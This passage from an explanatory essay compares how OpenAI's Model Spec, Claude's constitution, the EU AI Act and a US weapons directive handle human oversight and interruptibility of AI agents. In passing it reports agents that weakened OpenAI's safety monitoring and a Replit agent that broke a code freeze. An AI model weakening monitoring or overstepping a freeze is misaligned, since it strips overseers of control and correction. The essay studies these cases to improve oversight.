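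Under the new text, an agent that knows its user well can also tell them when it predicts they will regret an angry e-mail. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that predicting someone's choice is different from that person having made it. So if the receipts agent is 95% sure that the developer would accept the outside company, it has a reason to recommend the company, but it doesn't have the developer's approval.

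No simple experiment can test this principle, because people can care about making a choice themselves even when someone else predicts it correctly. Surveys support it as a statement of what many people want. Park and colleagues' experiment adds a practical reason for caution, since participants often preferred an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option the researchers expected them to favour.

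Another new section, on oversight, requires the model to support people's attempts to monitor it, correct it and shut it down, to make its actions easy to follow, and to report signs that oversight has failed. The model should also tell people when it disagrees with their decisions. OpenAI published the section nine days after it described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. Those cases show why the rules matter, but there has been little time to see whether they change how models behave.

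*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Such tests are useful because OpenAI had acknowledged in the 2025 text that its models did not yet fully match it. But they measure the model's compliance, not the user's understanding. An agent could pass every test of whether it asks before exceeding a budget while its user approves each request without reading it. Researchers would need an experiment with people, such as Yan's, to show that the rules on scope leave users in effective control.

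### Claude's constitution and the case for judgement

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It explains its reasons at length in the constitution it published in January 2026, so that Claude can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision made the two documents more different.

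Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within its assigned task. If Claude thinks a decision is mistaken, it should say so and then respect the decision of the person it is working for. For example, if a developer wants to fix a bug in a way Claude considers poor, Claude can explain its objection so that the developer can make a better-informed choice, but it should then make the fix the developer asked for.

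Raising a concern doesn't always change the decision. The captain of the Vincennes fired even though an officer had suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. One case can't establish how often people ignore such warnings, and none of the experiments described so far measures how often an agent's objection improves a person's decision. A useful objection would probably include something the person can check, such as the altitude on the display.

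Claude should also share relevant information by default, without being asked. Other considerations can outweigh this, such as when the information isn't useful enough or could endanger someone else. The drone experiments support volunteering information to people who lack it, but *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* reports no improvement from extra messages between agents.

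Anthropic wants Claude to keep working on long tasks where it can, for example by asking a question and doing other work while it waits for an answer. It also wants Claude to take particular care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Results from Wang and colleagues' model support asking early, while there is other work to do, although the model's simulated manager did not tire of questions.

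The constitution is firmer about oversight. Claude may disagree with the people responsible for it and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not lie to them, sabotage their work or resist when they try to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic gives these prohibitions priority over Claude's other values for now, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

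The best argument for relying on judgement is that nobody can list every important decision in advance. The developer set a $50 budget and a Friday deadline but said nothing about the customers' addresses. An agent with good judgement would still recognise that giving those addresses to another company is a different kind of choice from picking a font. It could also skip a question that the rules technically require but the developer would find absurd. Anthropic adds that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it helps nobody might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is meant to help.

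Anthropic itself acknowledges that explicit limits make an agent's behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to spot, and that a clever argument is less likely to talk the agent out of a fixed rule. Software outside the agent can also enforce a limit of $4,000, but not good judgement. Limits matter most when the agent's judgement fails, as when OpenAI's agents misread routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. But OpenAI already had written rules on scope when it reported those cases, so written limits alone were not enough either.

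The two companies' approaches overlap. Anthropic includes a short list of things Claude must never do, and OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. There is little evidence on which approach keeps people better informed or in control. A fair test would give the same model a fixed scope in some runs and general guidance in others, present it with surprises such as the firewall, and count both the decisions reserved for people that it made alone and the needless questions it asked.

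For the receipts task, it would be sensible to set a fixed ban on sending customers' data to new companies without approval, enforce it through the agent's access rights, and leave everything else to the agent's judgement. The ban would protect the developer if the agent misjudged the situation, and the agent could still use its judgement on problems that nobody thought to ban.

### Two sets of government rules

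Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk in most cases, but one that sends receipts for an online shop would not.

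These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 names automation bias. A system's provider must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it gives recommendations. Experiments support this concern. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing study did worse when a display gave them wrong information than when they had no display.

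Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, however. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Designs that make people pause or decide first, like those Buçinca and colleagues tested, have done somewhat better. A company that only added a warning about automation bias to its recruitment agent might comply with that part of Article 14 but barely change how its recruiters decide.

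For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features, the law also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps if the second person examines the evidence independently. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also affects teams, and the Vincennes captain's superior agreed to the engagement without any usable data of his own. A second approval works better when the reviewer sees the original images before the system's result.

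The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a commander may exercise judgement by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets itself.

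The word "appropriate" gives the military flexibility but makes the main rule almost impossible to test. Hawley described a similar problem with Patriot, whose crews were ordered to maintain "positive human control," which nobody had clearly defined. The directive's more specific rules are easier to assess. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. This resembles a scope of autonomy with a time limit. The public evidence described so far doesn't show how well such limits work in combat.

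The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and training in what the system can and cannot do. The Patriot shootings are evidence for all three requirements, since the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" seems to have lost track of the system's mode. Weapons that need special approval from senior officials must meet these requirements first. The directive exempts some defensive systems from that senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot's automatic mode and the Vincennes's Aegis system were built for much the same purpose. The speed of such attacks is a good reason to automate the defense, but it also gives operators less time to correct a mistake.

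### Interruptibility as a requirement

All five documents require some way of overruling or stopping the system, and accident investigations support this. But these controls only work if people know when and how to use them. One crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX saved the plane using switches that didn't help the next crew, who didn't know about MCAS or what had worked the day before.

Article 14 has the most precise wording on what should happen next. A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This addresses Bainbridge's point that operators must stabilise some processes before shutting them down. A button that just froze a coding agent halfway through replacing the shop's mail code would not be enough.

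OpenAI addressed the same problem by requiring agents to plan for an abrupt shutdown before taking irreversible steps. The receipts agent could build the new mail code beside the old code and switch over only after a test receipt had arrived. A developer could then stop it at any point before the switch and lose only the unfinished work. After the switch, one command should restore the old code, though it could not recall addresses the outside company had already received.

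The documents also differ in how much they rely on the agent behaving well. The rules against resisting shutdown in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution work only if training has succeeded, but a manual override or cutting off access can work even if the agent misbehaves. The Replit case supports also having these external controls, because nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. For example, a developer should be able to revoke the agent's password for the mail system without the agent's cooperation.

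Experiments provide little evidence on how well people use such controls with language-model agents. A company could cheaply gather some of the missing evidence by stopping its agent at random points in a copy of the system and checking each time whether receipts still go out. It could also test its developers by having the agent begin something harmful in that copy and measuring how long they take to notice, stop it and get the old mail code running again.
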